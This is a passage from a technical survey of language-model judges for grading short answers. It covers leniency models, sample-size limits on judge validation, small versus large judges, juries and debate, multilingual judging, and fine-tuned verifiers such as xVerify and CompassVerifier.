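Ten of the eleven language models in the experiment were too generous as judges, giving a higher average score than people did. Thakur and colleagues describe this tendency with two probabilities. P_c is the probability that the judge applies the grading standard properly and gives the right verdict. Otherwise, the judge guesses, and P_+ is the probability that it guesses "correct", whether or not the answer is correct.

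A correct answer can win acceptance in two ways, through a proper verdict or a lucky guess. A wrong answer can be rejected in two ways as well. This gives:

- sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c)P_+
- specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+)

Adding the two makes P_+ disappear:

sensitivity + specificity = 2P_c + (1 − P_c) = 1 + P_c

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so J equals P_c. In this model, J is the share of verdicts in which the judge is actually grading and not guessing. P_+ can be recovered from the two error rates:

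P_+ = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)]

It is 0.5 when the judge errs at the same rate on correct and wrong answers, and close to 1 when nearly all its errors are on wrong answers.

Thakur and colleagues estimate two probabilities for each judge: P_c, that it reaches the right verdict without guessing, and P_+, that it marks an answer correct when it does guess. For Mistral 7B, P_c is 0.70 and P_+ is 0.87, which gives a sensitivity of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.87, or 0.96, and a specificity of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.13, or 0.74. It therefore accepts nearly all correct answers and about a quarter of wrong ones. Llama-2 70B, with a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, rejects almost no correct answers but accepts about a third of wrong ones.

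If a system's true score is *s*, the share of its answers that the judge accepts is:

judge's score = P_c × s + (1 − P_c)P_+

If P_c and P_+ are the same for every system, a better system stays ahead, as with the simpler formula for lenient scores given earlier, but its lead shrinks to P_c times the true size. This explains how Mistral 7B could rank systems so well. A judge overrates systems whose true score is below P_+ and underrates those above it.

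Some of the published estimates do not fit the published scores. With a human average of 69.8, the formula predicts an average of 72.4 for Llama-3 70B, which matches the actual figure exactly. It predicts 74.9 for Mistral 7B, but the actual figure was 79.8, so that judge was probably more lenient than a specificity of 0.74 implies. Thakur and colleagues list a P_+ of 0.19 for JudgeLM, which would make it a harsh judge that accepts about 54% of answers. It accepted 74.5%, so the 0.19 looks like a mistake.

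The assumption that guesses don't depend on the answer is also too simple. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of wrong names but only 34% of underspecified answers, and no single P_+ describes both. The two parameters summarize a judge's performance on one particular mix of answers and can change with the mix.

### Checks since 2025

Newer papers usually validate a judge briefly, in an appendix, before using it to measure something else. In *EverMemOS*, which presents a memory system for chatbots, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) check the judge on 25 questions from LoCoMo and 25 from LongMemEval. Five paid raters, recruited online, graded each answer. In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) regraded 100 LoCoMo answers that a judge had scored with Mem0's generous prompt. *EvalMem* (2026), which traces memory systems' errors to storage, retrieval or answering, includes a check of 120 answers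 drawn at random from three benchmarks. Two trained annotators graded each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name, and a third settled disagreements.

| Check | Answers | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, LoCoMo | 25 | GPT-4o mini | 98.4% | 0.89 | 2 of 125 ratings |
| Hu and colleagues, LongMemEval | 25 | GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 0.98 | 1 of 125 ratings |
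| Shu and colleagues, LoCoMo | 100 | Mem0's prompt | 93% | 0.82 | 5 false acceptances, 2 false rejections |
| *EvalMem*, three benchmarks | 120 | GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 0.91 | 4, direction not stated |

The kappa for Shu and colleagues and the disagreement counts for Hu and colleagues are calculated from their published figures. Shi and colleagues' 93% agreement, after two labels were merged, is in the same range.

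Of these checks, only the one by Shu and colleagues allows a full breakdown of the judge's errors. People accepted 71 of the 100 answers and the judge accepted 74. The judge wrongly accepted five answers, which were incomplete lists or had mistakes in reasoning about time, and wrongly rejected two valid paraphrases. Its sensitivity was therefore 69 ÷ 71, or 97%, and its specificity was 24 ÷ 29, or 83%. In the leniency model, these rates give a P_c of 0.80 and a P_+ of 0.86. The judge made fewer errors than Mistral 7B did in 2024, but was lenient to almost the same degree.

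The judge's sensitivity and specificity in *EvalMem* depend on whether its four disagreements with human raters were false acceptances or false rejections, which the paper does not report. The kappa implies that about a quarter of the 120 answers, or roughly 30, were wrong. If all four disagreements were false acceptances, the judge's specificity was about 87%. If all four were false rejections, its specificity was 100% and its sensitivity about 96%. The paper describes the disagreements only by type: long answers that combined the right value with outdated details, replies to unanswerable questions that hedged before guessing, and dates worded differently from the reference.

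These figures are far better than those from the LoCoMo audit described earlier, in which experts reversed nearly one in five of a judge's rejections. Part of the reason may be that those experts had the whole conversation, while the raters for *EverMemOS* and *EvalMem* saw only the question, the reference and the reply, as a judge does. People who see the same three texts are likely to make the same mistakes as the judge about faulty references and relative dates. High agreement under those conditions therefore shows that the judge compares texts as people do, but not that the answers it accepts are true.

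Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from a judge. *EvalMem* reports both kinds of agreement for a related task, identifying the stage at which a memory system failed. Two annotators agreed on 95.8% of 450 decisions, and the judge agreed with the final human label on 94.4%. The judge's apparent error rate of 5.6% is only slightly higher than the 4.2% rate at which the annotators disagreed. The check of 120 graded answers has no comparable figure for agreement between human raters.

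A kappa in a benchmark paper may also be unrelated to the judge. In *SciEGQA*, a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.86 for agreement between two people auditing automatically generated training questions. Five language models grade the benchmark's answers, and this kappa does not measure how well they grade.

### What 25 answers can establish

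Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini verifies answers as reliably as people, but their 95% confidence interval for kappa on LoCoMo runs from 0.742 to 1.000. That range extends from below the agreement Thakur and colleagues found for Llama-3.1 8B to perfect agreement.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. An accuracy of 0.984 is 123 out of 125, so the calculation seems to count each of the five people's ratings separately. The usual approximation for the standard error of kappa is:

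SE = √[p_o(1 − p_o) ÷ N] ÷ (1 − p_e)

The approximation reproduces the published limits for both benchmarks when *N* is 125. But the judge gave each answer only one verdict, so the five ratings of an answer are not independent tests of the judge. If *N* is 25, the lower limit for LoCoMo falls to about 0.56. The approximation is rough for so small a sample, but it shows roughly how much the extra ratings narrowed the interval.

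The sample's main weakness is that it contained few wrong answers. The published accuracy, kappa and correlation fit only one pattern well, in which the judge accepted 23 of the 25 LoCoMo answers and rejected two, and one human rating differed from an acceptance and one from a rejection. In that pattern, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on all 25 answers. This is decent evidence about sensitivity, because a judge with a true sensitivity below 88% would accept all 23 correct answers less than 5% of the time.

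The specificity estimate rests on only two wrong answers, both of which the judge rejected. A judge that rejects only 23% of wrong answers would do the same about 5% of the time. Penfield Labs found that the same model, with the generous prompt, accepted 63% of wrong answers that stayed on topic. Such a judge would reject two out of two about 14% of the time, so two answers are too few to rule out that failure rate. Adding the LongMemEval half brings the number of wrong answers to about eight and raises the lower limit on specificity from 23% to about 69%.

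Specificity becomes harder to estimate as systems improve, because a random sample contains fewer wrong answers. If a system scores 93%, a random sample has about seven wrong answers per hundred. Estimating a specificity of 80% with a standard error of 5 points takes 64 wrong answers, so researchers would need to label more than 900 randomly chosen answers. Shu and colleagues graded 100 answers, of which 29 were wrong, and even that sample gives a 95% interval for specificity of roughly 65% to 92%.

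Sampling unevenly reduces the number of human labels needed to cover enough failures. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected human labels for 235 answers that GPT-4o had judged, drawn from factual, medical and conspiracy-related questions. They spread the sample across models, datasets, levels of warmth and evaluation outcomes so that they would not have to rely on chance to include enough failures.

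If people check accepted and rejected answers at different rates, the results need reweighting. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and rejects 100, and people check 100 from each group. They find that 5 of the accepted answers are wrong and 20 of the rejected ones are correct. Raw agreement in the sample is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. But each accepted answer in the sample represents nine in the full set, so the full set contains about 45 false acceptances and 20 false rejections, and agreement is 93.5%. Specificity is 80 ÷ (80 + 45), or 64%.

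Sampling answers at different levels of warmth also helps show whether the judge's errors vary with warmth. The study compares ordinary chatbots with versions trained to sound more caring, and finds that the warm versions make more errors, including 4.9 percentage points more on TriviaQA. A judge that marked correct answers wrong more often when they sounded sympathetic could create a gap of that size by itself, since good judges in the 2024 experiment gave some systems scores that were off by as much. A single overall agreement figure would not reveal this, so researchers who compare two groups of answers need the judge's error rates for each group.

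### Repeatability is not accuracy

Many papers support their scores by running the evaluation several times. Chhikara and colleagues, for example, scored each memory system on LoCoMo in ten runs and reported small standard deviations. Another run would therefore give nearly the same score, but that score can still be wrong, because a judge that accepts vague answers will accept them in all ten runs.

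A judge's total score can be stable even when its individual verdicts are not. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict every time on 1,440 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers and accepts or rejects the other 100 at random with equal probability. The number of those 100 it accepts has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5, which is 0.3 percentage points of the total score. Two runs would disagree on about 50 individual answers, but their total scores would be nearly the same. Averaging ten runs would reduce the noise to 0.1 points but would not reduce any bias.

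Comparing individual verdicts between runs is more informative. *EvalMem* kept the memory systems' answers fixed and repeated the whole diagnosis five times. Treating the five runs as raters gave a Fleiss' kappa, a version of Scott's pi for more than two raters, of at least 0.89. The rate of each kind of failure had a standard deviation of at most 0.25 points. The paper correctly presents these figures as measures of randomness in the diagnosis and reports the comparison with human labels separately.

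Making harmless changes to the input is a stricter test of a judge's consistency than repeating the same prompt, which at temperature 0 would not reveal sensitivity to the order of the reference answers. Thakur and colleagues presented the reference answers for each question in three orders. The larger judges usually gave the same verdict each time, while most of the smaller ones, though not Mistral 7B, were less consistent. Llama-2 7B accepted "Granite City" as the nickname of Aberdeen with the references in one order and rejected it in another. Judges were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference came early in the list.

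*EvalMem* regraded seven systems' LoCoMo answers with GPT-4o in place of GPT-5 mini. The average score moved by no more than 0.6 points and the ranking did not change, so the scores don't depend on the quirks of one model. But both judges come from OpenAI and may share biases, such as accepting incomplete answers, that this comparison can't detect.

Majority voting among several judges reduces occasional errors but not errors that most of the judges share. *SciEGQA* counts an answer as correct if at least three of five judges accept it. If each judge made an error on 10% of answers, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1%. But voting makes errors more likely on answers that most judges misread. In the trivia experiment, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 66% of underspecified answers. Five independent judges with the same acceptance rate would accept 78% of them by majority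 vote. The panel would still look more reliable than any one judge because its verdicts would change less from run to run.

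## How small a judge can be

In the 2024 trivia experiment by Thakur and colleagues, only GPT-4 Turbo and two models with 70 billion parameters came close to human agreement. In later studies, models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters graded some short answers almost as well as models more than 50 times their size. Small judges do best on numbers and short phrases in English. They do worse on unusual paraphrases and in some other languages, and minor changes to the prompt can shift their verdicts by several points.

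### What the reference answer adds

Chandak and colleagues tested several grading methods on MATH, a set of competition problems. They collected one model's answers to the hardest problems and used rule-based software to decide which answers were correct. The table shows how well each method agreed with the software. For the last two rows, the tested model answered multiple-choice versions of the same problems.

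| Way of grading | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option assessed separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

About half the answers were correct, so a pi of 0.97 means roughly 1.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and 0.72 means roughly 14%. Agreement fell far more when DeepSeek-V3 judged without the reference than when a model nearly 400 times smaller judged with it.

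Checking an answer without a reference answer can be almost as hard as solving the problem. Chandak and colleagues found that models of different sizes checked answers about as accurately as they produced them, and that smaller models were worse at checking. A judge that has a reference answer can grade problems it couldn't solve.

Mathematical answers are easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues ran a second test on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice benchmarks of difficult academic questions. They removed the options, let four large models answer freely, and used the correct option as the reference. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses per benchmark, using web searches and calculators. A response had to include everything in the reference, and a number could be off by at most 1%. The judges' prompt contained the same two rules.

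With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the other human grader did. The larger DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout disagreed with the human graders no more than the graders disagreed with each other. Judges that weren't given the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were wrong answers marked correct. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen3-4B as the judge changed the ranks of a few models, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

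These results cover only questions that suit the method. Chandak and colleagues kept a question only if both graders thought it was specific enough to answer without the options and had a single correct answer. That left 493 of the 800 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. A language model had removed over half of MMLU-Pro before the 800 were sampled. Few questions in law, psychology and history remained, while questions with numerical answers were often kept.

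The filtering was reasonable, since nobody can fairly grade an answer to a question that makes no sense without its options, but it also removed many of the cases on which graders disagree. For example, the question about when Caroline went to the support group might have failed the test for specificity. The same judge's agreement is likely to be lower on a benchmark that keeps such questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test answers designed to exploit the judge, such as vague replies or lists of guesses.

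In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) also found that small judges with a reference graded business and finance answers better than larger judges without one. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the work, the human labels cover 1,200 responses, and judges performed poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Good human-written references greatly improved the judges' agreement with people. A small judge depends heavily on the quality of its references because it is less likely to detect errors in them.

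### Sixteen small judges on the same answers

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) is the largest comparison of small judges. Two models, one much stronger than the other, each attempted 32,412 problems from eight benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test mathematics, and the other five use multiple-choice questions to test science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Sixteen judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then graded all 64,824 solutions against the reference answers.

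Each judge worked under one or both of two output limits: ten tokens, which allowed only a one-word verdict, and 8,192 tokens, which allowed it to reason at length first. The table shows how often 11 of the judges gave the right verdict.

| Judge | Parameters | Ten tokens | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
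| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

A script that accepted every solution would be right about 68% of the time, judging by the two solvers' published scores. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than that in both settings. Its 43% accuracy came mainly from wrong verdicts rather than formatting, since 94% of its ten-token replies contained a usable verdict. Qwen3-0.6B only matched the script when it had ten tokens.

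Accuracy rose steeply with model size up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of Phi-4, which is almost four times as large. A model's generation could matter more than its size. With ten tokens, Qwen3-1.7B beat the older Qwen2.5-7B by almost seven points, but Qwen2.5-7B was slightly ahead when both could reason.

Phi-4 had the highest score, 89.55%, but Laddha and colleagues report that 60–65% of the errors made by the top three judges were false acceptances. For Phi-4, that implies a sensitivity of about 94%, a kappa of about 0.75 and a specificity of about 79%, which means it accepted roughly one wrong solution in five.

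The true figures may be better, because the ground-truth labels came from a program rather than from people. The program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference. For multiple-choice questions, it looks for phrases such as "the answer is B". If it finds none, it can use the last option letter in the text, which could be wrong when a solution chooses one option and then discusses another.

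The scores may reflect such mistakes. On the two science benchmarks, the best judges from two model families all scored about 88%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, they all scored just under 80%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense the benchmark requires. But a judge given the correct option shouldn't need much common sense, and unrelated models are unlikely to reach the same limit by chance. Errors in the program's labels would be a simpler explanation. A human check of a few hundred disagreements could settle the question.

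### When reasoning improves a verdict

Reasoning before the verdict helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others, as the next table shows for Qwen3-4B. The second column, calculated from the solvers' scores, gives the result of accepting every solution.

| Benchmark | Accept everything | Qwen3-4B, ten tokens | Qwen3-4B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
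| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 69.7% | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 63.4% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 85.1% | 83.1% | 87.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.7% | 83.9% | 88.0% |
| HellaSwag | 61.4% | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| WinoGrande | 73.0% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 60.2% | 76.5% | 85.5% |

In mathematics, the judge usually has to compare only two numbers. If the reference is 24 and a solution takes several sensible steps before ending at 26, a one-word verdict depends on that mismatch. A judge that writes out its reasoning may retrace the solution, find the steps plausible and accept the wrong result. Laddha and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, whose judging accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it wrote out its reasoning, even though the prompt told it to ignore the solution's steps.

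WinoGrande asks which of two nouns a sentence refers to. With ten tokens, Qwen3-4B was slightly less accurate on it than a script that accepted every answer. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 23 points, which Laddha and colleagues explain by the several steps it takes to work out the reference. Qwen3-8B reached 93.8% with ten tokens, so the smaller model needed reasoning for a task the larger one could do without it.

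The overall scores show little of this effect because they count every solution equally, and GSM-Plus and HellaSwag supply almost two-thirds of the solutions. On that measure, reasoning improves Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 87.6% to 87.8%. If each benchmark counts equally, accuracy rises from 85.2% to 89.7%.

The split between subjects is only a tendency. Thirteen judges ran under both the 10-token and 8,192-token limits (the other three always reason and can't reach a verdict in ten tokens). One-word verdicts were better in mathematics for eight of the 13, and reasoning was better on the commonsense and misconception benchmarks for eight of the 13. Laddha and colleagues tested no limits in between, so the results don't show whether a single sentence, which the generous LoCoMo prompt requests, would be enough.

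For short factual answers, the best limit on a judge's written reasoning probably depends on how much work the comparison takes. Matching "7 May 2023" with "May 7th, 2023" needs no written reasoning. Matching it with "the day before 8 May 2023" requires a small calculation, and a 4-billion-parameter judge may get it right more often if it can write the calculation down.

### Juries, debates and changes of role

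Majority voting among small judges did little to make up for their size. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten three-member juries that could be formed from their five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone. That gap is half the standard error they report for scores at this level. Three judges that each erred independently 10.5% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 97% of the time. The judges must therefore have disagreed with the program on mostly the same solutions. This could be due to shared weaknesses or to mistakes in the program's labels, which voting cannot correct.

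Debate made the verdicts worse. Three judges first graded a solution separately. If they disagreed, each read the others' arguments and reconsidered, for up to five rounds. The best debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B at different temperatures and scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. In that debate, 35–40% of the initial disagreements ended with a correct judge changing to the wrong verdict. A debate between Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%.

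Laddha and colleagues also tested whether judges applied the same standard when the prompt gave them a role, such as a strict reviewer, a lenient teacher or a safety auditor. With ten tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across six roles, and Phi-4's by 0.55. The lenient role, which recommends partial credit, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when it could reason, because it began rejecting correct answers.

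Qwen3-4B improved under all six roles when it had ten tokens. The largest gain, 2.2 points, was slightly more than its gap to Phi-4 without a role, so for a judge of this size, rewording the prompt can matter as much as choosing a model three times larger. The lenient role also resembles the generous LoCoMo instruction, so a judge whose standard shifts this easily with the prompt needs testing with the benchmark's exact prompt.

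### Small and large judges compared directly

In preliminary tests, Saparina and Lapata found an average difference of 1.4% between their small and large Qwen3 judges. The judges were grading short answers to questions about a passage, which is closer to ordinary short-answer grading than mathematics is. Even this small difference could matter if one tested system paraphrases much more than the others, because the smaller judge was usually stricter.

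Among commercial models, a smaller judge can beat a larger one. *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) compared three OpenAI models with human graders on 18,000 solutions to 20 college algebra questions. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, were newer and cheaper than the third, GPT-4o. Each model graded every solution once, then ten more times for a majority vote. The last column is calculated from the results for each question.

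| Judge | Agreement, one verdict | Agreement, majority of ten | One verdict, without questions 6 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.4% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.3% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 91.9% | 92.8% |

GPT-4.1 nano's lead over GPT-4o came from only two questions, 6 and 13. Without them, GPT-4o moves ahead of nano, while mini stays in first place. On question 6, people marked 17% of the solutions correct, but GPT-4o accepted 44%. Its agreement with them was 67%, compared with 93% for nano. Nano also did poorly on some questions, including question 16, where it accepted only half as many solutions as people did. The comparison covers 18,000 solutions but only 20 questions, so one or two questions can decide the order.

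On question 9, all three judges accepted more than 90% of the solutions that people had marked wrong, so switching between them wouldn't have helped. They still agreed with the human marks about 90% of the time because most solutions to that question were correct. Bhandari and Pardos gave the judges the solution and the correct answer but not the question. If a question asks for an expression in a particular form, an equivalent expression in another form may be wrong, and a judge can't detect that without the question.

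### Names, paraphrases and other languages

A judge can accept "Natasha" for Barack Obama's daughter Sasha only if it knows that both names are hers. Small models generally remember fewer facts than large ones, so they are more likely to miss such a match, and reasoning won't help much if the model never learned the fact. The studies above don't measure these errors separately, and their mathematical and multiple-choice questions rarely test for them.

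*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a small model to grade using labeled sets of question, candidate answer, and reference answer. Such training may help a small judge recognize paraphrases, but it can't be expected to cover every alias, so the judge still needs a list of accepted names.

Languages other than English cause larger problems. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used the 14-billion-parameter version of M-Prometheus, a judge trained for multilingual grading. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 80.3% of 935 responses to questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, with a kappa of 0.60. In a pilot test, the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 77.4%, compared with 72.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

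The judge was too strict with free-text answers. On questions about the history, geography and culture of particular countries, its acceptance rate matched the human rate when the requested language was English or Korean, but was 11 points below the human rate for Chinese and 14 points below for Hindi. Each figure comes from only about 50 responses. On both free-text benchmarks, the judge also agreed with people less often when the question and response were in different languages.

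With multiple-choice questions, the same judge was far too lenient. It accepted 66% of the responses, while the human reviewers accepted 38%, and its specificity was only 53%. Some of this gap came from responses with the right option but a bad explanation, which the reviewers marked wrong. But the judge also accepted 55 responses with the wrong option. A simple program that compared option letters agreed with the reviewers' verdicts on the options 98% of the time.

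These errors would have changed a main finding of the study. Models were 19.8 percentage points more accurate on English multiple-choice questions than on Hindi ones when the program scored the answers, but only 3.8 points more accurate when the judge did. Given the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the gap would have shrunk only to about 10 points if it had been equally lenient in both languages. It therefore probably accepted a larger share of the wrong answers in Hindi than in English.

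A judge can be too lenient or too harsh in a language it handles less well. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges gave more lenient ratings in languages with less training data. Yeom and colleagues found errors in both directions with one judge. A benchmark in several languages needs a separate human check for each language and question type.

Larger models can do well outside English. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether replies to questions about short stories affirmed a given statement, denied it or took no clear side. It agreed with native readers on 95.5% of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese (kappa 0.89), and agreement was lowest in English. The task and languages differ from those of Yeom and colleagues, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using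 a stronger judge.

### Why the 2024 results looked worse

Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from newer models. Llama-2 7B was one of the weakest trivia judges, and its chat version also matched answers poorly when Chandak and colleagues tested it. Qwen3-4B came close to human agreement on the same responses, so easier questions or different labels can't explain the difference between the two models.

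The tasks also became easier to grade. The trivia judges struggled with incomplete answers, which people and judges graded under different rules. Chandak and colleagues filtered out vague questions and gave people and judges the same rules. In *SLMJURY*, most verdicts required only comparing numbers or option letters.

Finally, Thakur and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with people, while Laddha and colleagues measured agreement with a program. Phi-4's score of 89.55% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, which is no higher than the pi of 0.77 that the older Llama-3.1 8B achieved on trivia (the two measures barely differ here). Either Phi-4 is no better a judge than the older model, or the program's labels and the harder benchmarks lowered its score.

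The same judge can get very different results on the same benchmark. In Chandak and colleagues' test, Qwen3-1.7B disagreed with the grading software on about 1.5% of MATH answers. In *SLMJURY*, the disagreement rate on MATH solutions was 9.7% when the model could reason and 16.3% when it was limited to ten tokens. The two studies used different prompts, answering models and grading software, and only one used just the hardest problems. Anyone who chooses a 1.7-billion-parameter judge because of the first result could get an error rate closer to those in *SLMJURY*.

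## Small models trained to grade answers

A small judge can accept many wrong answers even when it has the reference answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers to numerical questions about solar cells. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on thousands of graded answers. The model learns its matching rules from these examples and can give its verdict in a single token.

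### An early classifier

In 2022, Bulian and colleagues built an answer-grading classifier from BERT-Base, a Google model with about 110 million parameters that processes text but does not generate it. To get realistic wrong answers for training, they split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five question-answering systems, each on four of the parts. Each system then answered the questions in the part left out of its training. This produced 9,090 pairs, each containing a reference answer and a system's answer that differed from it.

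Human raters first decided whether the second answer was completely different from the reference. If not, they decided whether it conveyed at least the same information, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading added. This definition of equivalence is asymmetric, since the second answer can be more informative than the reference but not less. The standard classifier was right on 89.7% of the test pairs, compared with 84.6% for a version that ignored the direction. Token F1 was right on 76.0% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 82.9% with a tuned cutoff. Two randomly chosen raters agreed 92% of the time, so the classifier had little room to improve.

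It did slightly worse on unfamiliar material, agreeing with the researchers' own verdicts on 87% of 300 answers from a different benchmark. Its training answers were all phrases copied from a passage, and in a small experiment it generally accepted answers with extra details, such as a middle name or a more exact date. A model that writes its own answers may invent such details.

### xVerify

Reasoning models make grading harder because their replies can contain pages of working and several abandoned answers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained graders for such replies in four steps:

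1. They collected 191,600 replies from 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks, using eight styles of prompt, and selected about 47,500 of them.
2. GPT-4o graded each selected reply twice, with different prompts. People then checked every reply in the test sets. In the training set, they checked only the harder math problems and the replies on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed.
3. They added altered forms of the same answers. For example, they replaced option letters with numerals, wrote mathematical answers in three to five equivalent ways, and changed "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B".
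4. They fine-tuned 14 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the resulting 43,204 training examples.

One test set came from the same benchmarks and models as the training data. A second, called the generalization set, came from seven other benchmarks and included replies from four new models. Each table cell gives accuracy on the first set, then on the second. CompassJudger-1 is a general judge trained to score and compare replies as well as check them.

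| Judge | All answers | Short answers | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 96.9%, 95.5% | 97.5%, 97.0% | 94.6%, 91.9% |
| xVerify-32B | 97.4%, 96.6% | 97.1%, 97.4% | 96.3%, 95.6% |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 91.7%, 92.0% | 96.1%, 96.9% | 84.3%, 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4%, 96.2% | 96.2%, 97.5% | 95.8%, 94.8% |

The smallest xVerify model beat a general judge 64 times its size by five points on the first test set. Most of that lead came from mathematics. On short answers, such as names and dates, the lead was 1.4 points, and on the new benchmarks it almost disappeared. This is good evidence that training can teach a tiny model to recognize equivalent formulas, but weaker evidence that it helps with short factual answers, which the larger judges already graded well.

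### CompassVerifier and its harder test

Four months later, *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of graders and a test for them, VerifierBench. The researchers started with more than 1.3 million replies from over 50 models. To remove the easy ones, they had three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, grade each reply without reasoning, and discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the remaining replies under several prompts. Replies on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool, and people labeled the rest. After further filtering, 2,817 replies remained in the test.

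The training set combined 54,420 answers from this process with 18,118 examples of rewritten formulas and 24,294 synthetic examples based on common grading mistakes. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter grader scored 57.9% on VerifierBench. Training on the 54,420 answers alone raised its accuracy to 84.0%, and adding the formulas and synthetic examples raised it to 87.5%.

VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", for replies that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. A reply may break off because of a token limit, so counting it as wrong can understate the model's knowledge. The label also covers faulty questions and reference answers. Researchers would want to separate these cases, since they can rerun a truncated reply but should repair or drop a faulty question. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4% when invalid answers counted as incorrect and 67.7% when it had to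 identify them. CompassVerifier-32B's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.4%.

The main results use F1 calculated from the judge's verdicts, not from shared words. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the judge's sensitivity. Averaged over four subject areas, F1 was 80.4 for CompassVerifier-3B and 87.7 for the 32B version. Three xVerify models scored between 69.1 and 70.4, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 69.8.

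| Answer type | Share of test | xVerify-0.5B | xVerify-8B | CompassVerifier-3B | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 31.6% | 96.6 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Sequence | 16.6% | 35.0 | 35.3 | 52.5 | 74.6 |
| Number | 15.4% | 37.8 | 36.3 | 65.1 | 74.7 |
| Short text | 12.6% | 36.6 | 28.1 | 59.9 | 79.8 |
| Formula | 12.2% | 22.0 | 24.8 | 57.4 | 71.4 |
| Several parts | 10.0% | 25.6 | 51.3 | 69.3 | 89.2 |
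| True or false | 1.6% | 59.5 | 71.1 | 86.4 | 95.8 |

xVerify-0.5B, the smallest xVerify model, matched CompassVerifier-3B on multiple-choice questions but did badly on sequences, where one misplaced item makes the whole answer wrong. In one example, the task is to put 17 words in alphabetical order, and the reply swaps "ocean" and "octennial". The model's accuracy on short text was 64.7%, compared with 97.5% for short answers on its developers' own test set.

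### Home advantage

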